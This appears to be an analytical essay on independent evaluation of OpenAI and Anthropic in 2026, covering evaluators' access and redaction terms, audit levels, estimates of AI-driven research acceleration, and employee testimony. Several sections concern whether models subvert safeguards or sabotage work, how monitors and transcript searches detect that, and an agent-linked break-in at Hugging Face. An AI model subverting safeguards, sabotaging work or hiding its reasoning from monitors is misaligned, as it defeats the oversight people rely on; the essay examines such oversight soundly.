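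Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published the terms of its work at OpenAI in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will spend six weeks there from early December, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. They can ask for more access, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. At least one of the models is for internal use only, and Transluce may not publish any results about such models, which are the ones the public can least observe for itself.

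If Transluce finds something alarming in an internal model, it can tell the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive the complete findings, which is better than a report that only OpenAI's managers see, but the published terms don't oblige it to act or to tell the public what it decided. The summer pilot had a weaker ending. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

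### Apollo's terms on redaction, employees and attestation

Six people from Apollo are due to spend four months inside OpenAI assessing four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting safeguards, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo plans one report on training and another on the remaining claims.

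OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Without seeing the withheld material, Apollo can't fully check whether OpenAI keeps this promise.

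A similar rule governs what Apollo can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not because it dislikes the conclusion. Apollo might therefore publish a finding that training had rewarded subversion but leave out the transcripts that support it. It could then explain how the omission affects a reader's ability to assess the finding. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot.

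OpenAI also decides which employees Apollo can interview, although Apollo can suggest names. If someone not on the list approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story. An employee who wanted to report a problem without telling a manager could not use this route.

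Apollo can't publish what an employee says, even in an approved interview, unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer says that a monitoring system was off for a week, for example, OpenAI must officially confirm the statement or Apollo must verify it from a source such as the system's logs. This rule protects OpenAI from an employee's mistake or faulty memory, but it also lets OpenAI keep a true statement out of the report when no record survives.

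But if OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. In Dye's theory of disclosure, a company can hide bad news because outsiders don't know whether there is any. A published refusal is useful because it shows them that a question exists and that OpenAI chose not to confirm an answer. Readers should look for these refusals in Apollo's reports and see whether they cluster around one subject.

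### The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei and Altman had promised to embed evaluators, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Hinton and Narayanan, who often disagree about AI, were both among them. So were people from Transluce and METR, who would benefit from better terms. The letter sets five conditions:

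1. Evaluators are independent and keep full editorial control. They are not owned or governed by a frontier developer, have no other significant business with one, and take no payment that depends on their findings.
2. Companies embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report disagreements.
3. Evaluators are open about their methods, access and terms, and can talk to the company's board without a filter. Companies may redact only to protect critical interests such as security and privacy, and within a time limit.
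4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators, who also have funding that would survive an unflattering report.
5. Evaluators have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees doing comparable work, including candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff.

Accenture appears to fail the first condition because of its joint business with Anthropic. The fee alone would be acceptable, since the Forum rules out only rewards that depend on the findings. METR's and Transluce's unpaid work comes closer to meeting the condition. METR's June post on GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet it, because METR needed company approval to publish and so didn't have full editorial control.

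OpenAI does well on the second condition. Its four evaluators have different specialities, so one might catch a weakness that another misses. Anthropic has fewer named evaluators, although it plans to add non-profits.

None of the arrangements with known redaction terms clearly satisfies the third condition. The Forum would let companies redact only to protect certain critical interests, but Anthropic can redact non-public information in general from METR's report, and OpenAI can do the same to Transluce's. A company could use such a right to remove a fact that was merely embarrassing. Transluce also cannot publish anything about internal-only models, which is more restrictive than redaction. However, it can contact the board committee directly, which does fit the condition.

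Protection from retaliation is the hardest condition to judge from a contract. METR receives large donations that OpenAI and Anthropic can't cut off, but either company could decline to invite it back. Employees are also vulnerable. Two of the three employees OpenAI dismissed in October linked their dismissal to how they had communicated with outside evaluators, a link OpenAI disputes.

On the fifth condition, Anthropic's promise to Accenture is the strongest on paper, but outsiders can't yet tell how it works in practice. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce fails this condition by Transluce's own account, which called its access "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce has promised to publish a report that follows AEF-1, the Forum's standard for describing an evaluator's working conditions, and that report will make such comparisons easier.

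### Altman's pledge of "employee-like access"

Altman promised on 12 September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI. As soon as the agreements appeared in November, critics compared them with that promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. Reading Slack would let an evaluator see what staff say to each other, including worries they don't mention in arranged interviews.

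Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cited a footnote in which OpenAI said that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. In October, METR had said that ideal access to code and infrastructure would be comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones also objected that OpenAI could approve team members and choose interviewees. The magazine disclosed that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but OpenAI wrote the footnote, so that evidence doesn't depend on the magazine's fairness.

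OpenAI replied to NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can seek official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to sensitive tools and models that matter most for assessing its safety claims.

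OpenAI has let in four capable organisations that could embarrass it, though no law required it to. Some screening is reasonable, because a company has to know who is reading its source code. But this isn't employee-like access, since employees don't normally need permission to discuss their work with a colleague. Mowshowitz concludes that people should welcome the programme but also say plainly that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

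The dispute got worse in early December. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation of the "initial access" OpenAI intended to give, and said he was disappointed at an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued. Elbadil's Arabic story *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026) reports that an OpenAI employee replied that the "part" was the complete training run of a frontier model.

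These statements may all be accurate. A complete training run would be good evidence of whether training rewarded subversion, but little evidence of whether models attempted subversion when staff were using them. Nightingale judged the access insufficient for the claims Apollo was supposed to assess. But OpenAI had announced the assessment in two stages, so it may have intended to give more access later.

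Apollo's complaint is a good sign for its independence, because it could lose the project for complaining. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Readers can better judge the access once Apollo publishes its second report, which should cover internal use and list any questions Apollo could not assess.

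### Why access is not evidence

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has published the objection that access is not evidence. A company can announce that evaluators are spending months in its offices, and the public may feel reassured before the evaluators have learned anything. Full access also does little for evaluators who lack the time or methods to examine what they see.

Three outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face had two days on site, later extended to six, according to Mother Jones. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as "significantly worse" than that of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The researchers' openness about this makes their report more trustworthy,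 but readers should be cautious about any finding that rests only on the agents' analysis.

A small calculation shows how little a clean search may establish. Suppose evaluators read 1,000 randomly selected transcripts of a model's work and find no sabotage. If a fraction p of all transcripts contained sabotage, the chance of finding none would be:

P(no cases found) = (1 − p)^1,000

This probability is about 5% when the true rate, p, is 0.3%. The evaluators can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below 0.3%, but not that it is zero. In a collection as large as the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched, a rate of 0.3% would mean about 1.4 million cases.

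The calculation assumes that the evaluators recognise sabotage whenever they read it. It also assumes that the transcripts are a random sample. If the company selected them, a clean result is much weaker evidence. A good report should state how many records the evaluators examined, who selected them, and how often the search method found examples the evaluators had planted to test it.

### The White House accord and the case for professional audits

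On 29 September 2026, the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a copy of a CNBC report. The Associated Press reported that it also covers internal controls and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it morally binding.

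ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI saying its November agreements support its commitments under the accord. This may well be true, because the quoted clause doesn't specify how much the evaluator must see or publish. A company could satisfy the accord while giving an evaluator far less than employee-like access.

OpenAI and Anthropic both have reasons to want voluntary evaluation to look sufficient. Faisal reports that OpenAI has resisted publicly led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate frontier models. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, criticises Anthropic for circulating a draft federal bill that would stop US states from requiring independent evaluations. Even an honest, competent outside evaluation can help a company argue against regulation.

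In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage and colleagues argue for making outside evaluation more like a profession. In an audit, as they define it, a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information rigorously verifies a developer's safety and security claims and assesses its systems and practices against relevant standards. Unlike an open-ended research project inside a company, which may still discover something important, an audit has to reach a conclusion about a stated claim.

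One proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. AAL-1 is an audit of one system over a limited period, in which the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At higher levels the auditor sees more of the organisation and takes less on trust. AAL-4 requires continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. That might be good enough to support a treaty between rival countries. The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

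By this description, Transluce's six-week pilot is close to AAL-1. OpenAI selects the tests and the models, and Transluce would struggle to detect deliberate deception. A label such as AAL-1 would help readers, because "embedded" describes where the evaluators work but not how much confidence their conclusion deserves. Brundage has a stake in the idea, since he runs an institute that promotes AI auditing. The levels will be useful only if somebody other than the audited company decides which one an audit has reached.

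### What financial auditors and rating agencies can teach

Critics quoted by CNBC compare the present arrangements to asking the biggest banks to prevent a financial crisis. Auditors, who check companies for a fee, are a closer comparison. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for selling it other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts, and the US Congress then banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Anthropic's joint business group with Accenture is the sort of relationship that worried Congress.

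Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict, because bond issuers usually pay for their own ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that disliked an agency's opinion of its mortgage securities could take its business to another agency. A frontier developer that dislikes an evaluator's report could likewise invite a different evaluator next time, even if neither evaluator takes payment.

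An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Factories there had been choosing and paying the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were above it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to assign auditors at random to some factories, pay them from a central fund and recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory had met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

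Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central fund would be harder in frontier AI than in Gujarat. The regulator in Gujarat could require an audit and choose who did it, but evaluators can work inside OpenAI only if the company agrees. A central fund would end Accenture's dependence on Anthropic's fee, but METR and Transluce already work without payment and depend on the companies for access instead. Few organisations have the necessary skills, so random assignment would also sometimes choose the wrong specialist.

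An AI evaluator's conclusions are also harder to recheck than a factory inspector's or an accountant's. A second inspector can measure a factory's smoke again, and accountants have detailed rules about what counts as a debt. Evaluators have no agreed measure of whether a model is likely to subvert its safeguards, so two competent teams could examine the same records and disagree. Some conclusions also can't be checked against later events. Investors eventually learned how many highly rated mortgage securities had failed, but evaluators have no similar track record on catastrophic risks because the catastrophes they assess have never happened.

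## A worked example: how fast Anthropic's models were improving in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and METR published several estimates of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The estimates range from 1.5x to 12x, largely because they measure different things. Some compare the models' pace of improvement with that of earlier years. Others compare it with the pace Anthropic would have achieved over the same period without AI. The largest are employees' guesses about their own output.

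The number 2 matters most because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold where AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Models that speed up research help build better models, which may speed it up further. Dangerous abilities could then appear before anyone has prepared for them.

### The February report and METR's review

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Much of the evidence was internal to the company. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it included tests of AI research skills, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of staff about their use of the model.

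METR reviewed the report in May and accepted its conclusion, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. It agreed because, since the model's release, METR's own evaluations had indicated that Opus 4.6 was incapable of research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of them. The second reason is weaker, since a company could automate part of its research without telling anyone.

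METR also found that Anthropic had mistakenly counted one employee's missing answer to a survey question as a "no". This would hardly matter in a survey of thousands, but METR had already criticised the sample as too small. If 19 out of 20 employees say that a model can't replace a researcher and the last one doesn't answer, reporting "20 out of 20" instead of "19 out of 19, with one missing" wrongly rules out the possibility that the last employee thinks it can.

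METR's most important objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the chance of a large acceleration before full automation. A company can double its pace while people still direct all the work. The February report's evidence did not adequately support its answer about full automation, and the report gave almost no information about speed.

METR posted two reviews of the report, one of the version it first received and one that allowed for changes Anthropic planned to make. It recommends the first review. Someone who reads only a corrected risk report won't learn what the company got wrong.

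### Employees' estimates in the spring

In March Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic also reported an eightfold rise in the lines of code each engineer wrote per day, but said this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity because it measures quantity, not quality.

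Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examined what the poll would mean if it were literally true. If AI let every employee do the same work four times as fast, the author's best guess was that AI progress would be only 1.75 times as fast, because research also needs computing power for experiments. But he didn't believe the fourfold figure. He estimated, with low confidence, that staff worked about 1.55 times as fast, and he thought well-informed Anthropic employees would put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

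### "Not yet" twice as fast

On 14 August Anthropic published its second risk report. By then Claude was writing a large majority of the code going into the company's products and internal systems. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed. Any speedup from 1.1 to 1.9 times fits that description, so a reader could not tell whether Anthropic was far from its threshold or close to it.

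The report still rated the risk from automated research as low, though "with noticeably less conviction" than before, in the words of rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

In the November review in which METR found that the public report had understated the acceleration, it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Both judgements can be right, because the threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high. The second puts in doubt Anthropic's claim that the models had "not yet" crossed it, which readers in August could not have known.

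### What "Claude leads 26%" measures

In September Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which grades the company's AI research tasks from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", Claude can complete most of a task from a brief instruction, with a person overseeing it. Claude had reached that level for 26% of the measured work by August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. It had not reached AL5 in any area.

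It's tempting to read 26% as a measure of speed. Suppose that the index weights tasks by the time they used to take, that the tasks Claude leads now take no time at all, and that everything else takes as long as before. Research would then be faster by a factor of:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

The real factor could be higher, because AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work and probably sped up some of the rest. It could be lower, because the tasks that Claude leads still take some time and people have to check the results. The index is better evidence of how Anthropic's work is changing than of how fast its models are improving.

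Anthropic also used its own models for the ratings, as it acknowledged in its September post. If a newer Claude rates AI's contribution higher than an older one would, the index could rise without any change in the work. That is unlikely to explain a rise from under 1% to 26%, but it is a good reason to ask for a sample of tasks that people have also rated.

Anthropic published its next estimates in system cards. The card for Claude Opus 5.5, which it released on 22 September, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to thezvi. The card for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave about 1.7. Anthropic had given no number in August, so these figures don't show whether research sped up in the weeks after the August report.

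### METR's assessment in November

METR worked on its assessment from 12 August to 29 October and published it on 5 November. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and staff numbers, measures of how efficiently the company trained its models, internal surveys, and data on spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews, which by agreement left out the most sensitive topics. The published list of what METR received includes scores and sample tasks from the unreleased models, but not access to the models.

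METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers, whom it considered the best-informed people on the subject. The two researchers collected data, did analysis and commented on METR's work. Their help probably kept METR from misreading unfamiliar records, but their mistaken assumptions, if they had any, could also have passed into METR's estimate.

The clearest number comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that this estimate is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The two estimates share much of the same data, so the 1.9 is an update of the 1.7 and not an independent confirmation.

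METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or to 3. In his summary, thezvi calls this wider range a confidence interval, but METR didn't calculate it from the scores. The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 allows for noise in one index, whereas the wider range is METR's opinion of how far off its estimate might be for any reason, including that the index might not measure the right thing.

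Most of the METR staff who worked on the project believe the doubling happened, though Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions internal disagreements and uncertainty. But METR had not expected to find much acceleration, according to thezvi, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year. People who report a result they didn't expect are less likely to have found it only because they were looking for it.

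METR also listed ways the estimate could be wrong. It could be too high if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, because a company that falls behind its rivals and then catches up will appear to accelerate even if its research methods are no better than theirs. It could be too low because some growth rates had risen further in the most recent data, and an average since October 2025 would hide part of that rise. AECI has also sometimes understated the growth in models' real-world effects.

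### Why a twelvefold gain can go with a doubling

In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express.

Even if every answer was accurate, the models would not have to improve 12 times as fast. Suppose that an improvement to a model used to take 100 days, of which researchers spent 50 on programming and analysis and 50 waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes their part 12 times as fast, it takes about 4 days, but the experiments still take 50. The total falls to 54 days, and the pace rises by a factor of:

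100 ÷ 54 ≈ 1.85

The 50-day figure is invented, but the limit applies to any process in which AI speeds up only one part. In this example, the pace could never quite double, even if the researchers' part took no time.

Redwood's estimate allows a rough check. Suppose that the pace of progress grows as a fixed power, a, of the speed at which staff work. Redwood's guess that a fourfold speed-up gives 1.75 times the progress then determines a:

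4^a = 1.75

a ≈ 0.4

If staff really worked twelve times as fast, they would make 12^0.4, or about 2.7, times as much progress. Doubling progress would require them to work only five or six times as fast. METR's central estimate therefore fits better with a speed-up about half as large as employees reported, though 2.7 is within its range.

Employees probably exaggerate without meaning to. AI makes some tasks so quick that staff do work they would otherwise have skipped, such as building a tool that saves ten minutes. If an employee counts that tool as the full time it would have taken to write by hand, their estimate of their own output rises sharply while the company gains very little. People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. They were using much weaker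 tools than Anthropic's staff have now, so the trial is evidence about self-assessment rather than about today's models.

METR called the Slack polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't translate directly into gains for the whole company. The rise from 6 to 12 may be a little more informative than either number alone, if the same kinds of people answered each time and exaggerated by the same amount. But the polls were informal, so different kinds of people may have answered each time.

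### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. According to Infobae, METR considered this number very uncertain. METR's summary uses only the phrase "a majority", and a careful reporter would do the same.

The 80% applies to the increase in pace, not to all of Anthropic's progress. If the pace went from 1 to 2, AI contributed 0.8 of the increase, so it would have raised the pace to 1.8 by itself. If the causes multiply instead of adding, the figure is 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Both figures are just short of the factor of 2 in Anthropic's threshold. But Anthropic was already using some AI in its research before October 2025, so a comparison with no AI would give a higher figure. The evidence isn't precise enough to show which side of the threshold Anthropic is on.

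METR could not compare Anthropic with an otherwise identical company that used no AI, so it had to rule out other causes and judge what was left. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025.

New training methods can also speed up progress without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch compared several curves by how well each predicted data it had not been fitted to. This method can show that a trend has changed but can't identify the cause, and a curve of Anthropic's scores has the same limitation. The case that AI caused most of the acceleration therefore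 depends on internal records, and the public can't see the most informative of them.

### What Anthropic removed, and why

Anthropic redacted a lot of material from METR's full report of about 100 pages, including the detailed description of the data and METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR had seen no sign of a limit on computing power, data or new methods that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But it said it was not confident, and it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as more details came in. Because the analysis is missing, readers are less able to check this finding than any other.

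Benjamin Todd nevertheless extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research starting in mid-2027, and thezvi wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, less than a year away. Both forecasts assume that nothing will slow the trend, and the missing pages were about whether anything would.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made it harder for others to check METR's work. But he wrote that an explanation of exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". He believed Anthropic had made the right call and said it was still assessing the pros and cons.

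The defence is plausible. If a way of using AI agents has doubled Anthropic's pace, describing it could help every rival. Anthropic also let METR publish the alarming conclusion, which a company trying to hide the problem would have removed first. But the same redactions could be made for commercial or safety reasons, so outsiders can't tell which reason was decisive in a given case. The roadmap argument is also much stronger for withholding training methods than for withholding a chart that omits them.

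METR admitted that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret the evidence as a whole. Publishing it would have let other specialists argue for a different interpretation, but might not have settled the question because the evidence was ambiguous.

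The sceptic Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, complained that the public "got the verdict without the evidence". He is right about the evidence behind the causes and the bottlenecks, but the AECI result is public, along with its interval. Thezvi instead took the redactions as a sign that METR had a stronger case than it could publish. That may be true, but readers can't count unseen evidence as support for either side. Thezvi also suggests, crediting the journalist Kelsey Piper, that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the full report.

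A separate October arrangement may produce reports that are easier to check. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees now have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic can redact only limited categories of information, such as customer data and some details of model design.

### The threshold in November

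Ajeya Cotra of METR thought, from her reading of the assessment and of Anthropic's policy, that Anthropic had already met its threshold while its prospectus still said only that it might soon do so. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic amended the prospectus again on 10 November and announced that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

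In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic said that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

Anthropic's announcement of 10 November brought its position closer to that of its critics. In August it had said the threshold was "not yet" met, but less than three months later it treated it as met without waiting for a model that clearly crossed it.

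McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stands against its safety policy. The analysis would be most useful if Anthropic gave the estimate with and without unreleased models, explained how it separates AI's contribution from other causes, and stated what result would lead it to conclude that the acceleration had stopped.

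### What a reader could reasonably believe at each date

| Date in 2026 | Reasonable belief | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 probably could not automate AI research; the speed-up was unknown | Anthropic's published evidence was too weak to establish its conclusion, and much of the rest was private |
| May | The same, with more confidence | METR's review supported the conclusion but gave no figure for speed |
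| Mid-August | AI was making Anthropic's research noticeably faster, perhaps by less than a factor of 2 | Anthropic gave no number, and its best tests had stopped registering progress |
| Late September | The speed-up was probably 1.5 or more, and Claude was doing a rapidly growing share of the work | Every figure came from Anthropic, and its own models had rated the work |
| 5 November | Anthropic's models were very probably improving faster than before on well-specified tasks, at about twice the earlier rate; AI was probably the main cause | The public could not see most of the key evidence, and messier work might not have sped up as much |
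| 10 November | Anthropic itself expected AI to double the pace of progress | The company based its decision on future models, and METR's range still ran from 1.3 to 3 |

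## How to weigh employees, leaks and press reports

METR based its estimate of Anthropic's pace partly on interviews with staff. Most readers can't interview staff themselves, but some employees address the public directly in open letters, resignation statements and posts on X, and others talk to reporters who agree not to name them.

### What employees can add

Company reports such as system cards rarely mention internal disagreements or research that managers blocked, but press reports sometimes do. Windows Central, citing WIRED, reported that Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher at OpenAI, told colleagues in a farewell message that his team was becoming the company's "de facto advocacy arm". OpenAI's chief strategy officer rejected the claim in an internal memo.

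An employee usually sees only part of a company, so readers should separate what an employee saw from what they concluded. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) about a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI. He also suspected that several safety researchers had quit because they thought OpenAI was unprepared for what it was building, but he could not speak for all of them. His account of the obstacles to publishing deserves more weight than his guess about other people's motives.

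Many employees own shares in the company or will receive them if they stay. A warning that might lower the value of those shares is therefore more likely to be sincere. NDTV reported in September 2026 that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill all humans, left before his equity vested. Giving up money is good evidence that he meant the warning, though it doesn't make his forecast accurate. Owning shares is also a reason to discount an employee's enthusiastic post about the next model.

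Strong convictions affect how people interpret ambiguous evidence. Someone who thinks AI could destroy humanity may find a strange test result alarming, while a colleague who expects AI to cure cancer may call it a bug. A grievance can also affect interpretation, so it helps to check whether a dismissed employee made the same complaint before losing the job.

Legal risk makes insiders' testimony vague. An insider who says only that "the public would be worried" may be avoiding a lawsuit or may have nothing specific to report, and readers can't tell which. Reporters don't always press for details. In Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, the writer admits to a natural sympathy for insiders who warn of problems that haven't happened yet.

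### From non-disparagement terms to "Pacing the Frontier"

Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company or mention the agreement itself. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox, and OpenAI soon dropped them and released former staff from them. That July Anthropic's Sam McCandlish acknowledged that his company had put non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements and said it was removing them. Such terms deter criticism but not praise, so a lack of critics among former staff is poor evidence that they were content.

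In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees, eleven of them from OpenAI, published a letter asking for a "right to warn". They wrote that "AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", a line quoted in NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. They wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and outside experts, and protection for going public if that failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because those laws mostly cover illegal acts, and many of the dangers they feared were legal.

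Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, complaining of growing limits on what he could publish. In a blog post quoted by Fortune (2024), he also wrote that people often dismiss warnings about AI from industry as hype. Critics outside the companies face the objection that they haven't seen the evidence.

After the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced models. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, one signatory, Jasmine Wang of OpenAI, put the total at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8–10% of all staff at frontier developers. Her guess implies about 14,000 to 17,000 staff in total.

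The signatures show that worry about speed extends well beyond a few dissidents. But most signatories know only their own company's models, and many had probably read the same reports, so the signatures aren't 1,386 independent observations of how fast AI is improving. The roughly 90% who didn't sign weren't necessarily opposed, since some may have feared for their jobs or never seen the letter.

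Resignations can also repeat evidence that is already public. Coxon said METR's August report on the break-in had shocked him. He worked at Anthropic, so his resignation adds nothing to METR's findings about OpenAI's agents, though he can describe what his own colleagues believed. David Robinson worked on OpenAI's Safety Systems team until September, so he is a better witness to that company's culture than Coxon. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports that he wrote in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI's "unimpeded optimism" had made things dangerous, although optimism is a matter of judgement.

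### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 September 2026 the news site The Information claimed that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made the model more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI was investigating a leak, which suggests that at least part of the story came from inside the company.

The fullest account of what followed is a Wall Street Journal article, republished by the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI's security staff asked Wang and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had set messages on the app Signal to disappear. A week later, OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings.

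| Employee | Reason the employee says OpenAI gave | The employee's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Mikita Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared company secrets |
| Tomek Korbak | He communicated with METR through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job |
| Jasmine Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it |

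OpenAI says publicly that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it denied firing them for raising safety concerns and said it had found a serious breach of trust that their public letter didn't mention. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR each had broken policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI also told the Journal that it had not approved Signal, but that using the app was not the only reason for the firings. It said it had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox in itself.

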